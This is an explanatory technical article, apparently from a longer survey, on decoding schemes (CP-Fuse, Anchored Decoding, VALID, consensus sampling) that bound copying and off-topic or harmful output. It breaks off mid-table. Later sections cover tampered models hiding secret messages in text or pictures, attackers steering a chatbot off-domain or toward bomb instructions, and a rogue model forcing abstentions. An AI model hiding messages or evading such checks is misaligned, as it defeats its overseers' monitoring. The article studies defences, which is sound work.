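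The gap grows quickly with length. After 100 such choices, the stopping rule finishes with probability 3 × 10⁻¹³, while the whole-answer overlap is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, nearly a billion times larger. When the models take turns being the less confident one, their differences partly cancel over a whole answer, but this doesn't help the stopping rule. The stopping rule has the same bound as the whole-answer check and abstains more often, but it avoids finishing drafts that would be rejected and can show text as it is generated.

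### Rescaling and continuing

A second rule avoids most of the stops. At each step, the system computes the overlap Zₜ of the two next-token distributions. If Zₜ is at least some threshold τ, the system takes the smaller of each token's two probabilities, divides these values by Zₜ so that they sum to 1, and draws the next token from the result. Otherwise, it abstains. Without the threshold, this is the token-level version of CP-Δ.

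Each division can raise a token's probability by a factor of 1/Zₜ, which is at most 1/τ. After T tokens, the system's probability for a text is therefore at most (1/τ)ᵀ times the smaller of the two models' probabilities. For 100 tokens, this factor can reach about 38,000 with τ = 0.9 and 2¹⁰⁰ with τ = 0.5.

Memorised text comes close to this worst case. Suppose model A has memorised a 50-token passage and assigns each correct next token a probability of 0.9993, while model B has not seen the passage and assigns each one 0.25. Every other token is 1,024 times as probable under B as under A. The overlap is then about 0.25 at every step, nearly all of it on the memorised token, because A assigns so little probability to the alternatives. Rescaling raises that token's probability from 0.25 to 0.997. Without a threshold, the system copies the whole passage 86% of the time, compared with 10% for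 the geometric-mean version. Model B alone would copy it with probability about 10⁻³⁰, and the system with the stopping rule is no more likely to copy it than B is. This is probably why token-level CP-Δ did so badly on Python code in the test by Abad and colleagues, since much of a program is fairly easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it.

With a threshold τ of 0.5, the system would stop at the first token of this passage. When one model is almost certain of a token, the overlap is roughly the other model's probability for it, so the system continues only while the other model gives each memorised token a probability of at least τ. But if model B gave every token in the passage a probability just above 0.5, the system would copy the passage nearly every time, although B alone would write it about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

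*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule without a threshold. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of one base model on each of several datasets, then combined the copies by taking the smallest probability any copy gave each token and rescaling. In one experiment, two models had learned to end every answer with a joke, but one had also learned to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". The combined system produced the joke in 305 of 320 answers and never produced either label. The two models' probabilities for the first token barely overlap, so the stopping rule would nearly always have abstained at once. A whole-answer check abstained on all 64 requests in the same setting.

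Another of their experiments shows a drawback of rescaling. Three models trained on bad medical advice gave bad answers 49% to 58% of the time, while three trained on harmless advice did so 2.5% to 6.25% of the time. When the researchers combined three models trained on bad advice with one trained on harmless advice, 13 of 80 answers (16%) were bad. Under the stopping rule, the rate could not have exceeded that of the harmless model. The size of the increase is uncertain because the 80 answers come from only 16 prompts, and the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 29%.

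### The arithmetic for 100 tokens

The C4 experiment gives an idea of how large these effects are for real models. For the models with 350 million parameters, Vyas and colleagues report an average kₓ of 0.228 per token and an average entropy of 3.225. Their table does not state its units. The paper takes logarithms to base 2 throughout, which would make both figures bits, but they look more like nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. (One nat is 1.44 bits.)

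The models' loss of 3.2 is the best clue. In bits, it would mean that they were about as uncertain as someone choosing between 9 equally likely tokens. In nats, the number is about 25, which is much more believable for such small models on web text. The entropy is almost equal to the loss, and the table gives kₓ as a percentage of the entropy, so all the figures are probably in nats. Here is the calculation for both units, if every token is average:

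| For 100 tokens | If the figures are nats | If the figures are bits |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap at each token | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Chance that the stopping rule finishes | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 7 million |
| Factor added to the bound by rescaling | 8 billion | 7 million |
| Probability of a typical text under the safe model | 10⁻¹⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁷ |
| Limit on that text's probability after rescaling | 10⁻¹³⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁰ |

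The second and third rows contain the same numbers because rescaling divides by exactly the probability that the stopping rule loses. A factor of 8 billion uses up only 7% of a typical text's surprisal, whichever unit is right. The stopping rule would be useless with these models. If the figures are in nats, it would have only an even chance of getting past the third token.

The true chance of finishing would be somewhat higher, because generation finishes much more often on texts where the models agree than on average texts. Larger models may also agree more, as the larger pair in the C4 experiment did. But a 50% chance of finishing 100 tokens would require a kₓ of about 0.007 nats, roughly a thirtieth of the measured value.

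The last row of the table does not apply to a passage that one model has memorised. In the example with models A and B, kₓ and model B's surprisal are both 2 bits at each token, so the rescaling factor almost completely cancels the passage's improbability.

### What to do after abstaining

If generation stops partway through a text, the bound still covers the part already written, but only in the sense that neither model was unlikely to begin that way. A safe model may often write harmless texts whose beginnings would be dangerous on their own. For example, a command that deletes one temporary folder can delete the whole disk if it is cut off after the first slash. Discarding unfinished text is safer for commands, code and medical instructions, but it means tokens cannot be shown as they arrive.

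Retrying until an answer is accepted restores the full factor in the table, for the same reason that restarts add a term to CP-k's limit.

The operator can instead *ask a person*. This works well when a person can recognise the problem, such as a copied paragraph that a search engine would find, but badly when the harm can't be seen by inspection. If the reviewer approves a rejected draft from model 1, the proof does not limit its risk, because the second model's probabilities no longer constrain the output. Having the person write the answer avoids this but takes much more work.

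When the system abstains, it can also *fall back on a trusted model* r by discarding the unfinished text and sending r the original prompt. The total risk is then at most the risk of the safer of the two original models, plus the abstention rate times r's risk. The system should discard the unfinished text because r could be far more likely to complete a half-copied passage than to produce the passage from scratch. When the system abstains often, most answers come from r, so users get roughly r's quality.

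Kalai and colleagues point out that if the guarantee relies on only one model being safe, an attacker who controls another can force the system to abstain. In the two-model rule, the tampered model only has to assign a near-zero probability to every token the other model might choose. The attacker could do this for selected prompts to control which requests go to the reviewer or the fallback model.

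Some published systems abstain at single tokens, but for different reasons. *LEMON* (2026) describes a system that samples one token at a time and either serves it or withholds it and halts. The decision is based on monitoring a single model, so the output's probability need not be related to the probability a second model would give it, and the event bound does not follow.

Narang and colleagues applied their minimum rule to commercial models. Each test paired a model with itself under two different hidden instructions, one mildly favouring pandas and the other eagles. The interface for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct returns only the five most probable tokens, and the one for Kimi K2.6 returns at most twenty. If the two lists share a token, the system rescales the probabilities and continues; otherwise it abstains. Across 200 requests to name a favourite animal, it abstained on 61 with GPT-3.5 and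 on 44 with Kimi. With Kimi, it abstained inside or just after the animal's name, where the lists had no token in common. The researchers had picked the mildest of several wordings because stronger ones caused more abstention, so the GPT-3.5 rate partly reflects that choice.

Another tested rule falls back on the base model at individual tokens. It changes the base model's probability for a token only if every fine-tuned model moves it in the same direction, and then by the smallest of those changes. Otherwise it keeps the base model's probability. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This rule reduced abstentions to 20 of 200 requests with GPT-3.5 and 1 of 200 with Kimi. In the medical experiment, with three of the four models trained on bad advice, 3 of 80 answers were bad, compared with 13 under the minimum rule. The base model gave only 1 bad answer in 80, and the rule would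 help much less if the base model were unsafe.

### CP-Fuse and the text so far

Token-level CP-Δ gives the two models equal weight at every token, even if one assigned the last 30 tokens probabilities near 1 and the other assigned them very low probabilities. CP-Fuse, from Abad and colleagues, never abstains, and it gives more weight to whichever model has assigned the text so far a lower probability.

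Let P be the probability that the combined system gives to the text so far. At each step, CP-Fuse chooses the next-token distribution p that makes the larger of these two quantities as small as possible:

KL(p ‖ q₁) + log₂(P / q₁(text so far))

KL(p ‖ q₂) + log₂(P / q₂(text so far))

In each line, the first term is the average amount that the next token will add to the log-ratio relative to that model, and the second is the log-ratio that has already built up. CP-Fuse therefore works one token at a time to keep the larger of the two totals low. The real aim is to minimise the KL divergence over whole texts, but that would take far too much computation.

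The solution always has the form p(v) ∝ q₁(v)^α × q₂(v)^β, with α and β at least zero. The geometric-mean version of CP-Δ fixes both at one half. CP-Fuse searches a small grid of α and β values at every token, which adds about 0.4 milliseconds. On one graphics processor, a pair of 7-billion-parameter models produced 15.8 tokens a second with CP-Fuse, compared with 16.3 for a single model.

Since P appears in both lines, only the difference between the models matters. Let D be model 1's lead in bits, which is log₂ of the text's probability under q₁ divided by its probability under q₂. Abad and colleagues prove what they call a balancing property. If D is positive and neither model gives any token a probability of exactly zero, one of two things must be true:

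- averaged over the next token, the log-probability of the extended text is the same under both models, so the next token is expected to cancel the lead;
- p is exactly q₂, so model 1 has no influence on the next token.

At the minimum, either the two quantities are equal, which gives the first case, or one is larger. If one is larger, CP-Fuse can reduce it by moving p closer to the corresponding model until the two are identical. That model cannot be q₁, because if p = q₁, the quantity for q₁ would be the smaller one.

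CP-Fuse therefore switches to q₂ completely when D is at least KL(q₂ ‖ q₁). In the tea example, it switches to model B when the text so far is at least 1.39 times as probable under A as under B, and to model A when the text is at least 1.23 times as probable under B as under A. The word "bowl" is six times as probable under B, so if the system writes it and then faces the same choice again, it draws the next word from A alone.

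For the 50-token passage that model A has memorised, the chance of continuing to copy changes like this:

| Memorised tokens written so far | Model A's lead | Chance that the next token is also copied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 bits | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 bits | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6 bits | 0.33 |
| 4 or more | 8 bits or more | 0.25 |

After four copied tokens, the system follows model B and has no special tendency to continue the passage. It copies all 50 tokens with probability about 2 × 10⁻²⁹, which is 24 times model B's own probability. Token-level CP-Δ with the same geometric-mean formula copies them with probability 10%.

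### What CP-Fuse does not guarantee

A result like this depends on the example. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that CP-Fuse "lacks formal protection guarantees". The balancing property holds on average over the next token, and a rare sequence can depart from that average. Even perfect balance would not give an event bound, because the combined system could still produce a text much more often than either model when both give it about the same probability. CP-Fuse also never abstains, so its factor c must be at least 1 divided by the models' whole-answer overlap, and this bound can be very large for long answers.

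In their main experiments, Abad and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. A greedy system always returns the same text for the same prompt, so that text has probability 1 and no useful event bound can hold for it. The experiments therefore measure how much CP-Fuse copied in practice but do not test a proven limit. CP-Fuse copied about as little when it drew tokens at random at a temperature of 1.3.

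### The CP-Fuse experiments

The experiments used the same pairs of heavily overtrained models that Abad and colleagues used to test CP-Δ. The models were Llama 2 7B for mathematics abstracts and short stories, and StarCoder 7B for Python code. The researchers prompted each system with the beginning of a training example and measured the longest exact match between the output and the original. The table gives the average match length in characters over the worst 5% of outputs, for whichever half of the data had the worse result.

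| System | Python code | Abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the text | 1,470 | 1,571 | 1,316 |
| Same, with an instruction not to copy | 1,373 | 1,023 | 1,118 |
| Filter that blocks ten-token matches | 165 | 111 | 64 |
| Token-level CP-Δ | 285 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |
| Model trained only on the other half | 45 | 42 | 26 |

The last row shows how much matching occurs without access to the text. CP-Fuse comes close to that level on stories and fairly close on abstracts. Its longest match on any abstract was 73 characters, while CP-Δ produced one of more than 500. Telling the model not to copy had little effect. The filter shortened the exact matches, but often only because the model added a space or a spelling mistake, as Ippolito and colleagues had found.

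The results for code are less clear. CP-Fuse scored 0.03 out of 1 on the plagiarism detector JPlag, which Abad and colleagues describe as close to no plagiarism, while the filter and CP-Δ scored at least 0.96. On a second detector, Dolos, CP-Fuse scored 0.70 and 0.71 on the two halves, while models that had never seen the code scored 0.35 and 0.40. Its score on BLEU, a measure of shared short phrases, was also more than three times as high as theirs. CP-Fuse seems to have stopped long exact copies of code while still reproducing some of its structure or wording.

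CP-Fuse's outputs were about as good as those of the two models it combines. On APPS, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, CP-Fuse solved 47%, the original models 42% and 43%, and the filter 32%. On two other programming tests, CP-Fuse was within about a percentage point of the originals. A language model judge gave CP-Fuse's stories 2.17 out of 5 for fluency, the same as the better of the two originals and well above the filter's 1.70. However, all of these models were heavily overtrained, and the comparison does not include a normally trained one.

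With less memorisation, CP-Fuse had a smaller advantage. When the researchers stopped training after 3 passes, the longest code matches averaged 159 characters for a single model, 70 for CP-Δ and 47 for CP-Fuse, compared with 39 for a model that had not seen the code. The experiment with 50 passes tested extreme memorisation, so it probably exaggerates the difference between the methods for ordinary training.

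The researchers also tried to make CP-Fuse copy by putting more of the original story in the prompt. Even with up to 1,024 tokens of it, exact matches stayed roughly the same length, and the BLEU score, a looser measure of overlap, rose slightly. Text in the prompt doesn't count towards either model's lead, so CP-Fuse starts with the two models level and moves towards the other model as soon as it begins to copy from one.

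Abad and colleagues put exact duplicates of some stories in both halves of the data to test what happens when the halves share protected texts. The longest matches averaged 26 characters with no duplicates, 30 when 10% of the stories were in both halves, 48 at 33%, and 748 at 66%. The figure for 33% is surprisingly low. When both models have memorised a story, they give it similar probabilities, so CP-Fuse should copy it freely, and a third of the stories should be more than enough to fill the worst 5% of outputs with long copies. Treating 33% as a safe level of duplication would therefore be unwise.

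Abad and colleagues recommend giving all the models the same data for tasks where copying is not a concern, and dividing only the sensitive material among them. This should make the models agree more on ordinary text, which would also help a system with the stopping rule finish its answers.

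## Checking a powerful model against a small trusted one

CP-Δ and CP-Fuse need two models of similar ability trained on separate protected texts. Few developers have such a pair, because most companies that release large models do not disclose their training data. An alternative is to compare a powerful model whose training data is unknown with a much smaller model trained on carefully chosen data. The small model can serve as the reference model for every protected work at once. However, it has learned much less, so a rule that keeps the system close to it can suppress useful knowledge along with copied text.

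### A budget for departing from the safe model

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, pair a "risky" model such as Llama 3.1 70B with a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, the system chooses the distribution p that is closest to the risky model's, within a limit on its distance from the safe model's:

minimise KL(p ‖ risky) subject to KL(p ‖ safe) ≤ kₜ

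If the risky model's distribution already satisfies the limit, the system uses it unchanged. Otherwise, the system uses a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions, p(v) ∝ safe(v)^(1−β) × risky(v)^β, and searches for the β between 0 and 1 that meets the limit exactly. When the limit kₜ is zero, the system follows the safe model.

The operator sets an average allowance of k nats per token and a maximum length of T tokens, which gives a total budget of K = kT. The limit for token t is

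kₜ = max(0, t × k − amount spent so far − debt)

The budget used so far is the sum of the KL divergences from the safe model at the earlier tokens. When the two models agree, the system uses little of the budget and saves the rest for later tokens. Disagreement comes in bursts, so a fixed limit per token would be too strict at some tokens and partly wasted at others.

The debt reduces the budget when the prompt looks memorised. For each token of the prompt, the system computes the log ratio of the token's probability under the risky model to its probability under the safe model. The debt is the average of the five largest positive values. With k = 1.5 and a debt of 6 nats, the first four tokens come from the safe model alone. He et al. found that copied passages usually start near the beginning of an output, so the debt restricts the system where copying is most likely. Removing the debt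 or fixing the allowance at every token gave a worse trade-off between copying and quality.

### What the budget guarantees

*Claim.* The KL divergence of the system's whole output from the safe model's is at most K.

*Proof.* By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. The rule for kₜ keeps the sum at or below t × k after t tokens, whichever tokens the system draws. After T tokens the sum is at most kT = K, so its expected value is also at most K.

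The system is therefore near access-free by KL divergence, so the proof limits the probability of copying a passage only to about K divided by the passage's surprisal under the safe model. Vijayavallabh's median surprisal for protected text works out at 3.2 nats per token. If protected text has similar surprisal under the safe models here, the limit for a typical passage is about 16% at k = 0.5, 47% at k = 1.5 and 94% at k = 3, and there is no limit from about k = 3.2 upwards.

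The method can prevent far more copying than its theorem guarantees. In the example of the 50-token passage that model A has memorised and model B has not, let A be the risky model and B the safe one. If the passage comes at the start of the output and k is 0.5, each memorised token has a probability of about 0.73. The system then copies the whole passage about once in 8 million attempts, although the theorem would allow it to do so in more than a third of them. But if the passage comes after 50 tokens on which the models agreed perfectly, the system has 25 nats of unused allowance. It can then follow A completely for 28 tokens before the allowance runs out, and it copies all 28 about 98% of the time. At any k above 1.38, the limit never takes effect on this passage, and the system copies all of it 96% of the time.

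He and colleagues also give a version that uses the maximum divergence. Its next-token distribution is

p(v) = min(c × risky(v), e^kₜ × safe(v))

where c is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. This version has a true event bound with a factor of e^K. With k = 1.5 and 200 tokens, the factor is about 10¹³⁰, while a typical protected passage of that length has a probability of around 10⁻²⁷⁸ under the safe model. The limit on copying it exactly is therefore about 10⁻¹⁴⁸, compared with 47% for the KL version at the same k.

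In the experiments, the maximum version had a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy. He and colleagues prefer the KL version because courts look at overall similarity rather than single high-probability tokens. This reason is weak because the maximum version also bounds the probability of whole texts, including any set of texts that a court would find similar. The maximum version is the better choice for an operator who wants a guarantee.

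### Copying and quality in the experiments

He and colleagues tested six pairs of models. The safe models were Comma 7B and TinyComma 1.8B, which the researchers trained themselves on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text. The risky models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. The researchers prompted each system with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and compared up to 200 tokens of its output with the real continuation. They also asked for biographies of 183 people and checked the claims against web searches.

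The results below are for TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B. A continuation counts as close to the original if it scores at least 0.4 out of 1 on a measure of shared words in the same order. A language model rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| System | Longest copied run, in words | Close to the original | Fluency | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 1.7 | 0% | 3.02 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 10.7 | 23.0% | 4.04 | 52% |
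| Anchored Decoding, k = 0.5 | 1.7 | 0% | 3.52 | 24% |
| Anchored Decoding, k = 1.5 | 1.7 | 0% | 3.86 | 48% |
| Anchored Decoding, k = 3 | 2.2 | 0.9% | 4.01 | 53% |
| Anchored Decoding, k = 5 | 3.5 | 4.3% | 4.02 | 53% |
| CP-Fuse | 2.3 | 0.1% | 3.21 | 20% |
| Filter that blocks three-token matches | 2.6 | 1.7% | 3.18 | 37% |

At k = 1.5, the system copied no more than TinyComma did and kept most of Llama's quality. CP-Fuse did poorly, but its designers intended it for two models of similar ability, and here it had to give TinyComma equal influence.

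In their main comparison, He and colleagues report the best quality each method reached while removing at least 75% of the risky model's excess copying. Anchored Decoding came first on fluency and factual accuracy for all six pairs. For the pair in the table, the chosen setting, k = 5, gives a budget of 1,000 nats over 200 tokens. That is more than the surprisal of a typical protected passage, so the theorem does not explain the reduction in copying at this setting.

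Adding the weak safe model reduced performance on ordinary tasks surprisingly little. TinyComma solved 1.8% of a set of programming problems, Llama solved 50.6%, and the combined system at k = 1.5 solved 48.8%. Accuracy on rare facts fell more, because a fact that only the risky model has learned uses up the budget just as a memorised sentence does. When asked about the South Korean singer IU, TinyComma described an American man who belonged to the Black Eyed Peas. The combined system described an actress born in Los Angeles at k = 0.5, and correctly described a singer born in Seoul at k = 1.

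The second model takes little compute to run because it is small. Generation was about 1.1 times slower than with Llama alone, and the first token took 196 milliseconds instead of 181.

### Models with different tokenisers

All of these calculations compare two probabilities for the same token, so both models must divide text into tokens in the same way. Only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 shared a tokeniser, because He and colleagues gave TinyComma the one Llama uses. For the other five pairs, they worked with bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English token is about four bytes long.

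The existing method ByteSampler turns a model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte. For each possible byte, it adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that match the bytes so far and continue with that byte. The conversion is exact and needs no further training. The system then applies the same rule to bytes, with a budget of k per byte, and the same proof holds.

With Comma 7B as the safe model and Llama 3.1 70B as the risky one, a budget of 0.5 nats per byte (roughly 2 nats per token) reduced the longest copied run from 10.4 words to 1.7. Fluency fell from 4.29 for Llama alone to 4.14, and the share of biographical claims with support fell from 52% to 47%.

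The byte version took 1.5 times as long as Llama alone to generate text. The first byte took 3.6 seconds, mainly because the system had to calculate the debt at every byte of the prompt. Without the debt, the first byte took 0.19 seconds.

### TokenSwap

TokenSwap, which Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi introduced in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025), uses a small model in a simpler way. It uses a list of about 110 common English words, such as "the", "of" and "because". At each step, the large model sets the total probability of the listed words, and the small model determines how that total is divided among them. All other tokens keep the probabilities the large model gave them. Smaller models tend to memorise less, so the output is likely to depart from a memorised sentence at one of its common words.

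The algorithm implies that the chance of copying a passage is at most the product, over its listed words, of the share that the small model gives to the correct word. If 20 of a passage's 50 tokens are listed words and each has a share of 0.4, that chance is at most about 1 in 90 million. But a phone number or a licence key contains no listed words, so the large model can reproduce it as often as before. TokenSwap therefore has no event bound relative to the small model, however little that model has memorised.

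He et al. tested TokenSwap with TinyComma as the small model and Llama 3.1 70B as the large one. The longest copied run averaged 2.6 words, the fluency score was 3.77, and 44% of biographical claims were supported. TokenSwap did better than CP-Fuse on both fluency and factual support, but worse than Anchored Decoding at k = 1.5, which also copied less.

### Rejecting answers outside a domain

A small trusted model can also keep a chatbot on its subject. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider a health chatbot that an attacker tricks into giving advice on tax fraud. Their algorithm, VALID, uses a large model L and a small guide model G trained only on text from the intended domain. For a prompt x, it works as follows:

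1. Draw an answer y from L, and let N be its length in tokens.
2. If log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) is at most k × N, return y.
3. Otherwise try again, and abstain after n failed attempts.

This is close to CP-k, but the threshold grows with the length of the answer, and the guide model never receives the prompt.

*Claim.* For every prompt x, the system returns y with probability at most n × 2^(kN) × G(y).

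*Proof.* As with CP-k, the test in step 2 ensures that each attempt draws and returns y with probability at most 2^(kN) × G(y). There are at most n attempts, so adding their probabilities gives the bound.

The bound does not depend on the prompt, so it holds for every prompt, including attacks not yet invented. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the answer "The cow drinks milk". If a prompt tells L to repeat that sentence, L gives it a very high probability, which makes the sentence more likely to fail the test. An attacker has to find a prompt that makes L likely to give the answer, but not so likely that the system rejects it. Even the best such prompt cannot raise the probability that the system outputs the answer above the bound. In Vyas and colleagues' schemes, by contrast, a prompt can loosen the bound, because the safe models also receive the prompt.

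VALID also makes errors because it ignores the prompt. A tax chatbot might reasonably answer "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due, but VALID could accept the same answer to a question about how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answers.

### Certified figures and rejection rates

Emde and colleagues call the bound for a single answer an atomic certificate. They calculated these certificates in the domains of Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical domain, L was Llama 3 8B, G had 184 million parameters, and the off-topic test used questions on non-medical subjects.

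When k was set so that the system rejected 10% of good answers, at least 95% of off-topic test answers in each of the three domains had a certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical test, the median certificate was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that L gave the answer with its ordinary prompt. Setting k to 5.35 best separated the two kinds of answer, rejecting 99% of off-topic answers and 1% of medical ones.

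A domain certificate is the largest atomic certificate in a set of forbidden answers. In practice, the researchers calculate it over a finite test set. In the medical domain, they could certify every off-topic test answer at 10⁻⁵ with one attempt per question, but the system then rejected 15% of good answers.

They also measured the effect on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions. Llama 3 8B scored 73.4% without restrictions, 66.7% with a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. L scored a point only if it chose correctly among yes, no and maybe, and the benchmark's own written answer passed VALID's test. The scores therefore do not show how often L would write a correct answer that passes.

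A weak trusted model affects Anchored Decoding and VALID differently. Anchored Decoding never abstains, so a weak safe model can make any sentence less accurate. VALID uses G only to accept or reject L's answers, so a weak G leads to more rejections but leaves accepted answers unchanged.

### One answer or the whole forbidden set

A domain certificate limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately, so the total probability of getting a forbidden answer can be much higher. Emde and colleagues recommend, for example, a certificate of about 10⁻⁹ for an operator who receives 10 requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer from the test set per year. This is right for one particular answer, but if a prompt could lead to any of a thousand forbidden answers, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, an attacker who sent it 10 times a second would get one of them nearly every day.

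The event bound would normally solve this by adding up G's probabilities over the whole set, but VALID's threshold grows with answer length. For 100-token answers and k = 5.35, the bound multiplies that sum by 2⁵³⁵, or about 10¹⁶¹. The bound is useful only if G's total probability of writing any off-topic answer of that length is below 10⁻¹⁶¹, and no small language model is that reliable. Even with k = 1, the factor would be about 10³⁰.

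A fixed threshold, as in CP-k, would restore a useful bound for the set but filter poorly. Suppose L gives every token a probability of 0.1, while G gives 0.05 to tokens in a good answer and 0.01 to tokens in an off-topic one. The log-ratio grows by 1 bit per token for the good answer and 3.3 bits per token for the off-topic one. A fixed threshold of 20 bits would reject a good answer of 25 tokens and accept an off-topic answer of 5 tokens.

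An attacker can also look for an answer with a weak certificate. Emde and colleagues describe a prompt that asks L to begin with a strange string of characters and then explain how to build a bomb. The string might make G assign an unusually high probability to the rest of the answer. The theorem would still hold for the combined answer, but the certificate could be much weaker than any in the test set. The researchers consider this attack difficult because the attacker cannot see G's probabilities and G was never trained on instructions for building a bomb.

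### Earlier work on private prediction

Privacy researchers had already used a trusted model to limit what a system reveals about private text. In *Submix* (Ginart et al., 2022), the trusted model is a public one, trained without the private text. The system fine-tunes copies of this model on separate parts of the private text. For each token, it mixes the copies' predictions with the public model's, giving the copies more weight when they agree. The guarantee, a relaxed form of differential privacy, limits how much the predictions can reveal about any one user's text. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes SubMix as the first method for private next-token prediction on models such as GPT-2.

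*Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings et al., 2024) presents PMixED, a method that applies differential privacy to the system's outputs. It limits how much one group of training examples can change the probabilities of those outputs. PMixED moves each private model's prediction towards the public model's until the two are close enough, averages the results and draws a token.

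A simplified version with the maximum divergence shows why this works. Suppose there are N private models, and after mixing, each gives every token between 1/c and c times its probability under the public model. The system averages them. If one group's data changes, only one of the N models changes. In the worst case, the other models all give a token 1/c times its public probability, and the changed model moves from 1/c to c. The average then rises by a factor of

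((N − 1)/c + c) / (N/c) = 1 + (c² − 1)/N

With c = 1.5 and 100 models, this is 1.0125 per token. The factors multiply, so over 1,000 tokens the limit is about 250,000. A private system can so answer only a limited number of queries before the guarantee becomes too weak. To keep better track of the total, PMixED uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL and the maximum divergence.

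Private prediction had generally performed worse than adding noise during training, the standard way to achieve differential privacy, but PMixED performed better than the standard method on two large datasets. A follow-up, *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024), measures the privacy loss of each prediction instead of always assuming the worst case. If the private predictions are too far from the public model's, the system draws the token from the public model alone.

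### Whether the trusted data is clean

All these guarantees depend on what the trusted model has learned. If both of Anchored Decoding's models have memorised a passage, copying it uses almost none of the budget. In the example with models A and B, if B gave each memorised token a probability of 0.99, copying would use less than 0.01 nats per token, and Anchored Decoding could output the whole passage even with a budget of k = 0.1.

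He and colleagues warn that openly licensed text can contain protected fragments, such as famous quotations in blog posts. A blogger who releases a post under an open licence has no right to license song lyrics quoted in it. To show that their safe models are clean, the researchers report that the documented training data excludes the 16 test novels and that the models hardly copied from them. This is good evidence for those novels, but lyrics, poems and well-known quotations are more likely to appear in openly licensed text. A developer could check these directly by calculating the probability that the safe model assigns to each one.

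Openly licensed text can also include insecure code or dangerous instructions, so a model that is a suitable reference for copyright may be a poor one for other risks.

The guide models in VALID have a similar problem. The medical guide was trained on PubMedQA and then on Llama 3 8B's answers to its questions, so anything Llama had memorised or picked up from poisoned data could reach the guide through those answers. The certificates remain valid because they use the guide's actual probabilities, but they could be weaker for untested answers. The computer science data contained apparently random characters and repeated phrases, even after cleaning. Similar sequences in the test data had the highest probabilities under both models, so Emde and colleagues reported the 99.99th percentile instead of the maximum for that domain. The most extreme test answers can therefore exceed the reported figure.

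Text can also be harmful without leaving the domain. Emde and colleagues expect a small guide to struggle to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A medical guide might give almost the same probability to "this drug is safe in pregnancy" and "this drug is unsafe in pregnancy". VALID would then offer no protection against the wrong one.

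## Consensus sampling against harm hidden in a minority of models

Anchored Decoding and VALID work only if the operator knows in advance which model to trust, but consensus sampling does not require this. The operator assumes that at least s of the k models are safe, and the bound on risk holds whichever ones they are. Kalai and colleagues designed the method for harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message in a picture or a deliberate flaw in a program.

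### Harms that inspection cannot find

Steganography means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary. Language models are well suited to it because they choose each token at random. A tampered model can replace the random numbers with numbers computed from a secret key and a message, and someone with the key can then recover the message from the text. *Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) describes such a scheme and proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can tell its output from the model's ordinary output without the key, even if the tester sends the model many prompts of their own. In one example, Llama 2 wrote an email for a student who wanted to ask a professor anonymously for an easier exam, and the text secretly contained the student's initials.

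Some schemes hide a message in text so that even unlimited computing power can't detect it, because text with a hidden message has exactly the same probability distribution as text without one. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) defines perfect security as this match between distributions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes Discop, a scheme that makes several copies of the next-token distribution and uses the message to choose which copy the token comes from, while keeping every token's usual probability.

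The guarantees in these proofs can fail in real software. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, which leaves traces, and *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) cites a method for detecting them. Rewriting a text often destroys a hidden message, and Zamir's scheme does not survive much editing, but Kalai and colleagues point to other schemes that survive paraphrasing.

For programs, *Cure of Computer Viruses* gives a short impossibility proof. Suppose a detector could decide whether any program is a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the detector classifies it as harmless, and does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus, so the detector is wrong either way. This result is weaker than Zamir's because it rules out only a detector that is right about every program. A reviewer may still find most real flaws, and Evans (2017),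 in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, argues for seeking methods that work well in practice even if none can work in theory.

Hidden messages can be detected only by comparing the probabilities that several models give the same output. Suppose a tampered model must hide a 67-bit number in a picture. Under the attacker's key, only about one in 2⁶⁷ ordinary pictures decodes to that number. The tampered model draws only those pictures, so on average it must give them about 2⁶⁷ times their ordinary probability. An honest model gives such a picture the same sort of probability as any other, so the tampering shows only in the gap between the two models' probabilities. Adam Kalai remarks in a talk about the method that people cannot make this comparison themselves, because nobody knows how likely they were to draw a particular picture of a cat.

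### The median distribution

Averaging the models' probabilities gives little protection. If one model out of three always returns a harmful answer, the average does so a third of the time. The median is much harder for one model to shift. The median distribution gives each output the median of the models' probabilities for it, divided by the sum of these medians over all outputs so that the probabilities add up to 1.

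In the table below, models A and B are the two from the tea example. Model C has been tampered with and always answers "boot", which stands for the harmful output.

| Next word | Model A | Model B | Model C | Median | Mean of all three | Mean of the two smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
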